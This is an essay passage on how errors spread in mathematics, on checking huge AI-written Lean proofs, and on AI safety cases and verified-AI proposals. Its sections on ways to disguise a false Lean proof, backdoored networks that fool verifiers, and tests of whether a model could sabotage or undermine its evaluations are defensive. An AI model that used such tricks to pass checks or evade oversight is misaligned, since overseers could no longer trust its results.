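Both inputs are only illustrations. In the sample that Lamport studied, at least 39% of the papers with errors had a false result, compared with the 5% assumed here. With that share, the chance that all 100 ancestors are true falls from 95% to 68%. If ancestors were false as often as all the papers in that sample (13%), that chance would be about one in a million. Mathematics would hardly work if that were typical and every theorem needed all its ancestors to be true. Heavily used results are probably more reliable than ordinary papers, and many theorems can remain true even if an ancestor is false.

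The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. To see how sharing a lemma changes the risk, compare 1,000 papers that each use a different lemma with 1,000 papers that all use the same one. Suppose each lemma has a 1% chance of being false, and a paper fails if its lemma is false.

| | 1,000 separate lemmas | One shared lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failed papers | 10 | 10 |
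| Chance that no paper fails | about 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance that more than 20 fail | less than 1 in 500 | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1% |

If each paper relies on its own lemma, a few papers will almost certainly fail, but the field as a whole is safe. When all 1,000 papers share a lemma, usually none fail, but there is a 1% chance that they all do. Protecting the shared lemma also takes much less work, because checking one proof covers every paper. Checkers should therefore start with the results that have the most dependents.

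### How much checking would be enough?

*Is This Correct?* (Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2022) models how errors persist, spread or stop. In the model, each new result builds on one earlier result, which is more likely to be one that already has many dependents. With probability *p*, whoever adds a new result also checks its ancestors, up to *k* steps back. If they find an error, everyone stops building on the results along that path. Other dependents of the same error remain in use until somebody checks them separately, much as Hinkkanen's readers could go on using a theorem that relied on Baker's.

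Suppose the process starts with one false result and nobody makes another mistake. If at least six authors in seven check five or more steps back, everything built on the error eventually goes out of use. If no more than one in four checks, the error may survive forever, however far back they look. It may also survive if authors check only two steps back, unless every author checks. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues leave open what happens when between one quarter and six sevenths of authors check.

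Deep checks still limit how far errors spread. If one author in four checks 26 steps back, the largest connected group of undetected false results almost certainly grows no faster than about the 0.55th power of the total number of results. For a million results, that is on the order of 2,000.

In the model in *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2023), each result can depend on several others, and authors can keep making new mistakes. Errors can then survive whenever authors check less often than they make mistakes, however deep the checks go. If 90% of authors check but each check misses half the errors it reaches, the effective checking rate is 45%. However, depending on several results can help, because a check can then find an error by more than one path. If every result depends on at least three others, even shallow checks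 can eliminate an initial error, provided they are frequent enough.

(Ben-Eliezer and colleagues made mistakes of their own. Brandenberger and Peter Gacs spotted some in an early version, and other readers later found errors in the proofs, which a revision corrects.)

Mathematicians almost certainly do not check five steps back for six papers out of seven. But the model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every result that depends on a false one as false, while many real theorems remain true even when a result used in their proof turns out to be wrong.

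### Why mathematics resists collapse

Some results have more than one proof. If two proofs are independent and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 0.25%. This calculation doesn't apply to Grunwald's and Whaples's proofs, which were not independent.

People also test a theorem when they use it. A false theorem contradicts true ones, so the more widely people apply it, the more likely they are to get an answer they know is wrong. An error can escape this test if it affects only cases that people seldom use. Most applications of Grunwald's theorem did not involve the degrees where it can fail, which helped the error survive but also meant that few results depended on the false cases.

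Many results that rely on a theorem need only a weaker version of it, because authors tend to cite the strongest result available. The theorem on cyclic algebras, the applications of Voevodsky's lemma and several results that had used Baker's theorem survived for this reason.

A proof can also survive many small errors if its overall plan is sound, which Granville calls a robust proof plan. Hirsch recounts the checking of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, which included 400 microfiche pages of diagrams and verifications. By 1981 Ulrich Schmidt had checked about 40% of 400 key pages, and 15 errors had needed correction. If the unchecked pages had errors at the same rate, roughly 22 more remained. Appel and Haken reported that every error found after publication took less than two weeks to repair. Hirsch still asked whether the theorem was proved in the same sense as the prime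 number theorem. The four-colour theorem has since been proved in Coq.

Armand Borel, also writing in the letters, believed in "the self-correcting power of mathematics". His examples support this, but correction depends on people doing the work and can take decades. Aschbacher and Smith needed about 1,200 pages to replace Mason's typescript. There may never be anyone willing to do that for an obscure result.

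### A network model of belief in proofs

If each step of a proof has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a proof with more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. Yet mathematicians are nearly certain of theorems with much longer proofs. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) proposes an explanation based on the network of claims inside a proof.

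In their model, a reader believes or disbelieves each claim and keeps revising these beliefs. A claim becomes more credible if the reader believes the claims it rests on or the claims that follow from it. For instance, a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 makes its axioms more credible, because everyone already knows the conclusion is true. A link of strength β between claims corresponds to an error rate of 1/(1 + *e*²ᵝ) per step, so stronger links mean fewer errors. The reader starts with a mild inclination to believe.

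Viteri and DeDeo ran the model on 48 proofs in Coq, with networks of 40 to 174,597 claims, and on four human texts: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius's *Conics*, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. As the error rate fell below roughly 10%, belief jumped from doubt to near certainty. At an error rate of 1%, average belief in the final theorem was above 0.99 for 36 of the 48 Coq proofs, so the simulated reader was surer of the theorem than of any single step. Average belief was 0.94 for Wiles's proof and 0.91 for the *Ethics*.

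Confidence can spread through a network of claims because many paths connect them. Each path gets weaker with every step, but the number of paths can grow fast enough to make up for it. Doubt can spread along the same paths. The networks also contain modules, groups of claims with more links to one another than to the rest, so a reader can come to accept or reject one module without changing their mind about everything else.

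However, strong belief in the conclusion can lower certainty in the proof if support from consequences becomes much stronger than support from premises. Doubts about the conclusion then spread back through the whole proof, even if the axioms are good.

The model describes belief rather than truth, and Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that a theorem with a faulty proof may win the same confidence because it has many reasonable consequences. They had no collection of invalid proofs, so they could not test whether faulty proofs have a different structure. They also did not test the model on readers. The network for Wiles's proof has just 142 claims because it includes only the dependencies that Wiles stated. The results therefore cannot show that modules would stop a real error from spreading, but they suggest why a false theorem can feel certain to people who know the subject well, as Kapranov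 and Voevodsky's did to Voevodsky for over twenty years.

### Where the analogy with safety arguments fails

Safety cases depend on shared claims, as proofs do, but they have much less of this protection because most safety claims have few independent lines of support. The Nimrod's safety from fire depended on keeping fuel away from hot ducts, because nothing in the compartment would have put a fire out. More documents or approvals would not have added independent support unless they drew on separate evidence.

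Counterexamples to safety claims are also harder to find. Anyone who doubted Grunwald's theorem could have refuted it on paper with the number 16. A safety claim usually concerns something rare, so a counterexample may not appear until there is an accident. Waiting for one is a poor test, because engineers would need about three million failure-free flying hours under the same conditions to conclude with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once per million hours. Near misses can give an earlier warning, but only if people treat them as evidence against the claim. The ruptured duct on XV227, for example, did not change the rating of hazard H73.

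People who rely on a safety case seldom test its reasoning, whereas a mathematician who applies a theorem may notice that it gives an absurd answer. The Nimrod's crews relied on its safety case every time they flew, mostly without knowing it existed. Each safe landing made the claim that the aircraft was safe look stronger, even though almost every flight could be expected to land safely whether the safety case was argued well or badly.

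Weaker versions of a claim are also less useful in a safety case. The theorem on algebras could still be proved from a weaker form of Grunwald's theorem, but "a fire is possible but unlikely" would not have justified the Nimrod's rating. An operator can sometimes repair a safety case by restricting the system's use, for example by banning air-to-air refuelling, but only if someone finds the error before the accident.

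Cryptographers, like mathematicians, can look for counterexamples without harming anyone. Inoue and Minematsu, for example, found the forgery against OCB2 on paper and published it. But an attacker who finds a flaw has a reason to keep it secret, so a lack of published attacks is weaker evidence for a security claim than a lack of known counterexamples is for a theorem.

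## Safeguards for proofs produced by AI

Mathematicians used to settle doubts about a proof by reading it, but the longest AI-written proofs have more than ten million lines of code, which is too many to read. If such a proof is written in Lean, people can build on it without reading it once it has passed several separate checks, each of which catches a different failure.

### Buzzard's four questions

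In his November 2026 post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about a Lean repository, especially one that AI has generated. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes them all. In substance, they are:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

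A reader has to judge the first question, as the mismatched statements in OpenAI's release showed. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* argues that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. This limit applies to translating mathematics in general, and a specialist can still check one clear statement.

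The second question can be hard to answer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could not make any claim about the code until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because unfamiliar code can delete a user's files.

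The third question is whether code that compiles proves what it appears to prove. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) explains that someone could make a false proof look valid by changing a definition or adding an axiom somewhere in millions of lines. Suppose a repository redefines the symbol for powers so that every power equals 1. The line *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* then looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means only that 1 + 1 ≠ 1.

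The fourth question covers cases like the false Collatz proof, where the kernel itself was at fault.

Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. After repairs, six kernels accepted all 26. However, thirteen statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files proved, which no kernel could have detected.

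### Axiom lists and fixed statements

In everyday use, Lean shows two blue ticks beside a finished theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the ticks appear even if the theorem uses another result whose proof is incomplete. A user can find such gaps by having Lean print the axioms the theorem depends on, because Lean records each missing proof as an extra axiom. For an ordinary complete proof, the list should contain at most Lean's three standard axioms.

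The list of axioms a proof depends on can change even when the written proof doesn't. Eight of Artificial Wasteland's theorems gained an extra standard axiom in a new version of Lean, because the new version used a different proof of a routine fact about equality. The theorems meant the same as before, but a published axiom list should name the Lean version that produced it.

Lean's developers class AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious, and recommend always running comparator on them. Comparator works in four steps:

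1. Someone the reader trusts writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem and leaves out the proof.
2. Comparator builds the AI's code in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the proved theorem is the one in the challenge file and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It replays the proof in Lean's kernel, an independent checker, or both.

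Comparator would reject the fake version of Fermat's Last Theorem if the challenge file took its definition of powers from Mathlib.

| Requirement | Failure it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist reads the statement and its definitions | a weaker or different theorem | a subtle mistake in a long list of definitions |
| Someone else compiles the code | broken code | missing proofs, changed definitions |
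| A printed list of axioms | missing proofs, assumed results, reliance on the compiler | changed definitions, kernel bugs |
| Comparison with a fixed statement | changed definitions or notation | a mistake in the fixed statement |
| Replay in independent checkers | a bug in one checker | bugs that an attacker combines, or that all the checkers share |

De Moura describes a command that exports a Lean project and rechecks it with Lean's own kernel and four others, so users no longer have to set up each checker separately. The command also runs a version of Lean's kernel that stops if the computer's memory becomes corrupted, instead of giving a wrong answer.

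### What people read for Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote the proof in eleven days in August 2026. The final theorem uses 29,511 other theorems. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean code they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

The agents wrote all the intermediate statements and usually checked one another's before trying to prove them. These checks caught several false statements early. They save time more than they protect the final theorem, because an agent would fail to prove a false statement anyway.

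Buzzard compiled the code, which took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, and ran comparator on it. In Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), he wrote that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing", because he was already 99.9% sure the theorem was true. Three months later, people had to rely on the same checks to settle a theorem that nobody had proved before.

### How the Riemann hypothesis was checked in a day

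On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, without a paper to referee. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of uncommented Lean. He chose not to publish a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, and he wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

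The statement was much easier to check. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about the zeta function, ζ. Its definition in Mathlib takes a few lines: for a complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Specialists had vetted this definition before the proof existed, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit the proof. For the classification of finite simple groups, by contrast, a reader has to check about 5,600 lines of new definitions.

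Volunteers began checking at once. By late evening Greenwich time on the day of the announcement, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that Lean's kernel had accepted each one. Two other checkers had also accepted the full exported proof, Nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. The proof's copies of Mathlib's files were identical to the official ones.

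The versions of the checkers con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one of its types. A newer version of con-leche accepted it. Another checker, Lean4lean, ran out of its allotted steps on five files and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Their announcement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), goes through Buzzard's four questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Comparator and con-leche had both confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly.

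| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | about 13 million | about 17 million |
| Statement people had to read | one line | a few lines, already in Mathlib |
| Axioms | the three standard ones | the three standard ones |
| Independent checkers | nanoda | nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and others |

The accounts differ on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the exported proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities listed it among the programs that had checked the proof. But Maier writes that by the morning of November 22, Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels had not finished their runs on the complete export, and comparator had not finished the kernel stages of its run on the main proof. Four other kernels had accepted the export by then, and no check had rejected the proof.

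On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that this version passed comparator with six kernels on November 26.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen intermediate claims to the Lean code. Mathematicians can already cite the theorem with confidence, but those who want to adapt its method have little to work from. Any informal account of the argument may also contain errors, since the Lean check does not cover it.

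### Records of what a proof assumes

A complete Lean proof must declare any unproved theorem it depends on, either as a condition in the statement or as an axiom. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) accepted that a proof might assume an important earlier result as an axiom if that result was too hard to formalise, but he thought every axiom made a proof "twice as hard to trust".

Mathematicians often don't list the assumptions in their written proofs. Buzzard mentions papers in his own field that assume results "known to the experts", and hopes formalisation will show exactly what they assume. Until then, an AI-written paper without Lean code could include a table of the theorems it cites, giving the exact statement used of each and whether it is published, formalised or itself AI-written. For OpenAI's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem, such a table would show immediately that the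 proof needs two other unconfirmed results from the same release.

The Fermat project had a record like this from the start. Claude worked on Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that DAPLab (2026) describes as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. If the agents had to replace a statement, they could see which other statements relied on it.

But a theorem in this tree may not mean what its name suggests. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had one AI agent compare parts of the code with the papers it is based on and a second agent challenge the first one's report. The classical proof shows that certain curves are modular. The textbook definition of "modular" involves a map from a standard curve, while the Lean definition requires only that two lists of numbers agree at suitable primes. Deriving the textbook version from the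 Lean one requires a further theorem, which Asher did not find in the code.

None of the differences Asher investigated was an error, and Fermat's Last Theorem is unaffected. But a mathematician who reuses an intermediate result should cite the formal statement rather than the famous theorem it resembles.

*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that automates part of this comparison by matching papers to Lean code. For each theorem, lemma or definition in a paper, LeanTrail selects up to 20 similar-looking pieces of Lean code, and a language model judges whether any of them states the same result. A separate program then follows the chosen statement's dependencies and looks for missing proofs. The model has no access to this program's findings and cannot change them, so its mistakes can't make an unproved result count as proved.

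One project examined with LeanTrail concerns sets of whole numbers that contain no three evenly spaced members. In the paper's main theorem, a single constant must work for every set, but the Lean version is weaker because it allows a different constant for each set. LeanTrail labels this theorem "Partial". Another result is stated correctly but relies on an unfinished proof, so its label is "Statement only".

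Venturim and colleagues tested LeanTrail on 98 items from three projects. It labelled 91.8% of them correctly with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. About half the items had no counterpart in the code, and both models nearly always labelled these correctly. Almost all the mistakes were among the other 48 items, about one in six of which were mislabelled. LeanTrail is useful for deciding what to read first, but a person still needs to confirm that an important statement matches the code.

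### Conditional results and the 3SUM hypothesis

A theorem can also state its assumption explicitly, which makes a later failure much easier to deal with. Computer science has many such theorems about how fast a problem can be solved.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of *n* whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. A simple algorithm takes about *n*² steps, and according to the 3SUM hypothesis, no algorithm can reduce the exponent below 2. A similar hypothesis sets a minimum exponent of 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which gives algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had produced the original proof, which they simplified and strengthened.

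The 3SUM hypothesis had implied, for instance, that it takes about *n*² steps to find out whether any three of *n* points lie on a line. If we turn each number *a* into the point (*a*, *a*³), three different numbers add up to zero exactly when their points lie on a line. For example, 1, 2 and −3 give (1, 1), (2, 8) and (−3, −27), which lie on a line of slope 7. A faster way to check for three points on a line would therefore give a faster way to solve 3SUM.

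This argument is still correct, and so is the theorem "if the 3SUM hypothesis is true, the line problem needs about *n*² steps". But since the hypothesis is false, the theorem now implies nothing about the line problem. We also can't conclude that a faster algorithm for finding lines exists, because the argument turns a fast method for lines into one for 3SUM, not the reverse.

When Baker's proof failed, someone had to check paper by paper which results relied on it. By contrast, authors who used the 3SUM hypothesis had stated it as a condition, so when it failed, readers could tell at once which results no longer applied.

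The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had the opposite effect. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and these now hold without that condition. Readers still have to check what each paper assumed, because some results depend on more general versions of the hypothesis. Alpöge also proved the version for Dirichlet L-functions, but results that assume it for wider families are still conditional.

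### How much a second AI reviewer adds

People increasingly use AI models to judge whether a formal statement matches a paper. A second model's approval is much weaker evidence of a match if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, random mistakes would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These results give little reason to treat two models as independent referees, although the study did not test proof checking.

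In the LeanTrail test, Venturim and colleagues ran each model three times. Gemini gave the same label in all three runs for 96 of the 98 items, and GPT-6 Sol did so for 97, so asking the same model again corrected almost nothing.

The two models made different kinds of mistakes. Of the items that Gemini labelled fully formalised, 17.9% were not. GPT-6 Sol never gave this label wrongly, but it applied it to only about half of the items that were fully formalised. Using both models could help, especially if a person examines every disagreement, though only seven of the 98 items were fully formalised.

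A calculation shows how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose 10% of proofs are flawed, and a reviewer approves every sound proof and 20% of the flawed ones.

| Who has approved the proof | Chance that it is flawed |
|---|---|
| nobody yet | 10% |
| one model | 2.2% |
| two models with independent errors | 0.4% |
| two models, where the second misses half of what the first missed | 1.1% |
| the same model twice, with the same errors | 2.2% |

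A second model's objections to a proof are more useful than its approval, because a person can often check a counterexample without trusting the model. Giving the second model a different task, such as testing the theorem on small cases, may also help, because it is then less likely to repeat the first model's reasoning.

### The dispute over formalising everything quickly

Some AI enthusiasts want to formalise all of mathematics now, as a legacy for future generations. The earlier cases offer some support for this. AI agents found a false claim that had gone unnoticed for 40 years in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and other papers that nobody has formalised probably contain similar errors. Buzzard expects formalisation to make refereeing far less painful and to expose incomplete arguments in the Langlands program, a large research programme in number theory.

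Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, share the goal but object to the hurry. They argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. A team of mathematicians was already formalising Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions when the company Math, Inc. produced an AI-written formalisation of them in February 2026. The team tried to clean up the company's code for dimension 8, then decided it was easier to throw it away and write their own, still with help from AI.

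They also doubt that Anthropic's Fermat code has much lasting value. Nobody seriously doubted either theorem, so formalising them is useful only if the code helps to generalise results, find connections and improve definitions. They write that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all", and fear that a rushed library would waste millions of dollars, discourage better work and set the field back by decades.

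That seems too strong when a theorem's truth is in doubt. They acknowledge that the Lean proof was important for OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations because the written proof was mostly incomprehensible. Even ugly code can show that an old theorem is true or expose a false lemma, as happened with the finite simple groups.

Their objection is more convincing for definitions than for proofs. A clumsy proof affects few people once a kernel has accepted it, but every theorem that uses a faulty definition may not mean what its readers think. Correcting a definition that thousands of theorems share could change all of them. AI agents can therefore write proofs as fast as kernels can check them, but specialists should read the definitions before anyone builds on them, starting with the most widely used.

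## Safeguards for formal safety cases about AI systems

Most steps in an AI safety case are judgements, which a proof assistant cannot check. Some researchers want to replace these judgements with proofs. That would remove some errors, but a proof about an AI system still depends on a description of the world, which may be wrong.

### What developers write

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how researchers adapted them to the most capable AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute made AI safety cases a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies.

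A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a certain harm, that outside restrictions prevent the harm, or that people can trust the system not to cause it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examine a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. Its top claim, that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, rests on two narrower claims: that the system would not give real help with conventional attacks, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

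Anthropic published a trial version of such a case in October 2025. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers all its models, including those it uses only internally. The report rates four risks: sabotage by an AI model, automated research that advances too fast, known chemical and biological weapons, and new chemical and biological weapons. It rates the first three "very low", adding "but not negligible" for two of them, and the last "low" with substantial uncertainty.

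The argument about sabotage, in which a model misuses its access to an organisation's systems, has these main parts:

| Claim | Main support | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained this way is unlikely to have dangerous goals | earlier models and the incentives in training | judgement |
| The model has no consistent dangerous goals | tests of its behaviour before release | measurement and interpretation |
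| The model could not have undermined those tests | tests of its ability to deceive and sabotage | measurement and interpretation |
| The model has limited ability to reason invisibly or work alone for long | tests of those abilities | measurement |
| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | a review of eight ways sabotage could happen | judgement |

None of these parts is a proof, and the measurements can be weak. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model and that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

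The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted all five, and four then agreed that the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly.

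METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, namely its own tests and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a scientific field. The safety case therefore had the equivalent of a gap in a proof.

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI developers mostly argue a finished system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, and testing is only one step. AI developers can do the same to some extent, for instance by changing how they train a model to limit its knowledge of weapons. But they cannot yet predict a model's abilities from its design, so their safety cases must rely more on tests.

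### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a more ambitious approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

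The guarantee can be a probability, such as a chance of harm below one in a million, instead of absolute safety.

Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The world model could be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to food and insulin. The specification could require that blood sugar never falls to a dangerous level. The verifier would have to prove that the pump meets this requirement in every situation the equations allow.

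The main objection is that the proof applies to the equations rather than to the patient. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin. If the equations leave this out, the pump could give a dangerous dose to someone who has just been for a run, even though the proof is valid.

Supporters can reply that a world model need not be exact. The equations could allow for a wide range of insulin sensitivity, and a separate program could stop the pump when readings no longer fit the equations. Writing the assumptions down also lets a doctor notice that exercise is missing. These are good replies for an insulin pump, because doctors know a lot about what can vary. They are much less convincing for an AI system that advises millions of people, since the world model would have to predict how those people behave and the specification would have to define harm. For general-purpose AI, it is more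 realistic to prove properties of individual pieces of software around the model.

### Verifiers that certified false properties

A verifier can make mistakes even when the world model is right. Programs that verify neural networks usually try to prove a limited property, such as that no small change to the pixels of a particular photograph will make the network misclassify it. Several studies have found verifiers certifying such properties for networks that lacked them.

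Because computers round numbers, a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic, or adds the numbers in a different order, may analyse a different calculation from the one the network performs. In the number format that most scientific software uses, for example, a computer rounds 10¹⁷ + 1 to 10¹⁷, so it calculates (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ as 0 but (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 as 1.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding to build networks that were far less robust than a leading verifier calculated. The verifier also missed a backdoor they had added, which makes a network misbehave when a certain pattern appears in its input. Slightly changing the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, defeated this attack, but the researchers expected that other attacks were possible.

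Zombori's networks were designed to make the verifier return wrong results, but Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), found false certificates for a network that nobody had tampered with. The verifier had certified that small changes to certain images could not affect the network's answer, but they found small changes that did.

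The computer that runs the network matters too, because different hardware can add the same numbers in a different order. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Attila Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on such details, and found that all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to them.

Verifiers can also have programming mistakes. Xingjian Zhou and colleagues (2024) created SoundnessBench, a set of neural networks and properties with known counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual searches. A verifier that certifies one of these properties must be wrong, and the test exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

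Rounding errors are tiny and seldom matter for ordinary inputs. But if a developer keeps training a network until it passes a verifier, training may produce a network that passes only because of the verifier's errors. A second verifier with different code and exact bounds on rounding would help, as with Lean.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Any estimate of a risk assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it is not. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Since the argument is either sound or not, there are two ways for X to happen:

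P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. A safety report estimates only P(X|A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. We think there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 risk of catastrophe if it is. Then

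P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been flawed.

| Risk in the report | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
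| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 900 |

The second row could describe a proof of safety. Proving that the risk is zero instead of one in a billion makes almost no difference unless the proof is also less likely to be flawed.

Ord and colleagues illustrate the problem with an American particle collider, the RHIC. Physicists had calculated that the risk of it producing "strange matter" that would destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Their calculation had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere.

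The safety argument relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind. But the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody could be alive to study the question on a planet that such a collision had destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, but it relied on further assumptions that could also be wrong.

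### Objections to these numbers

One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than the report's estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. But if a report already assumes that everyone dies, correcting its estimate of the damage can only lower it. As *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* points out, an asteroid that could kill everyone twice over is no worse than one that could do it once.

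A more serious problem is that the numbers are largely guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares them with engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, and decision-makers must use expert judgement when they have nothing better. That justifies making an estimate, but not trusting it to within a factor of ten. The risk if the argument is flawed is especially hard to judge, and changing that estimate from one in 1,000 to one in a million removes nearly all the extra risk in the table.

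The formula is more useful for working out what someone must believe to accept a risk. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive and a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They did not think anyone had justified a figure that low.

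Some critics worry that this reasoning would prohibit everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Others object that the extra risk can never disappear, because every argument might be flawed. Independent arguments can't eliminate that risk, but they can make it much smaller.

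Their own paper could also be wrong. Even with a 90% chance that we should simply believe the report's estimate of one in a billion, the remaining 10% would raise the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

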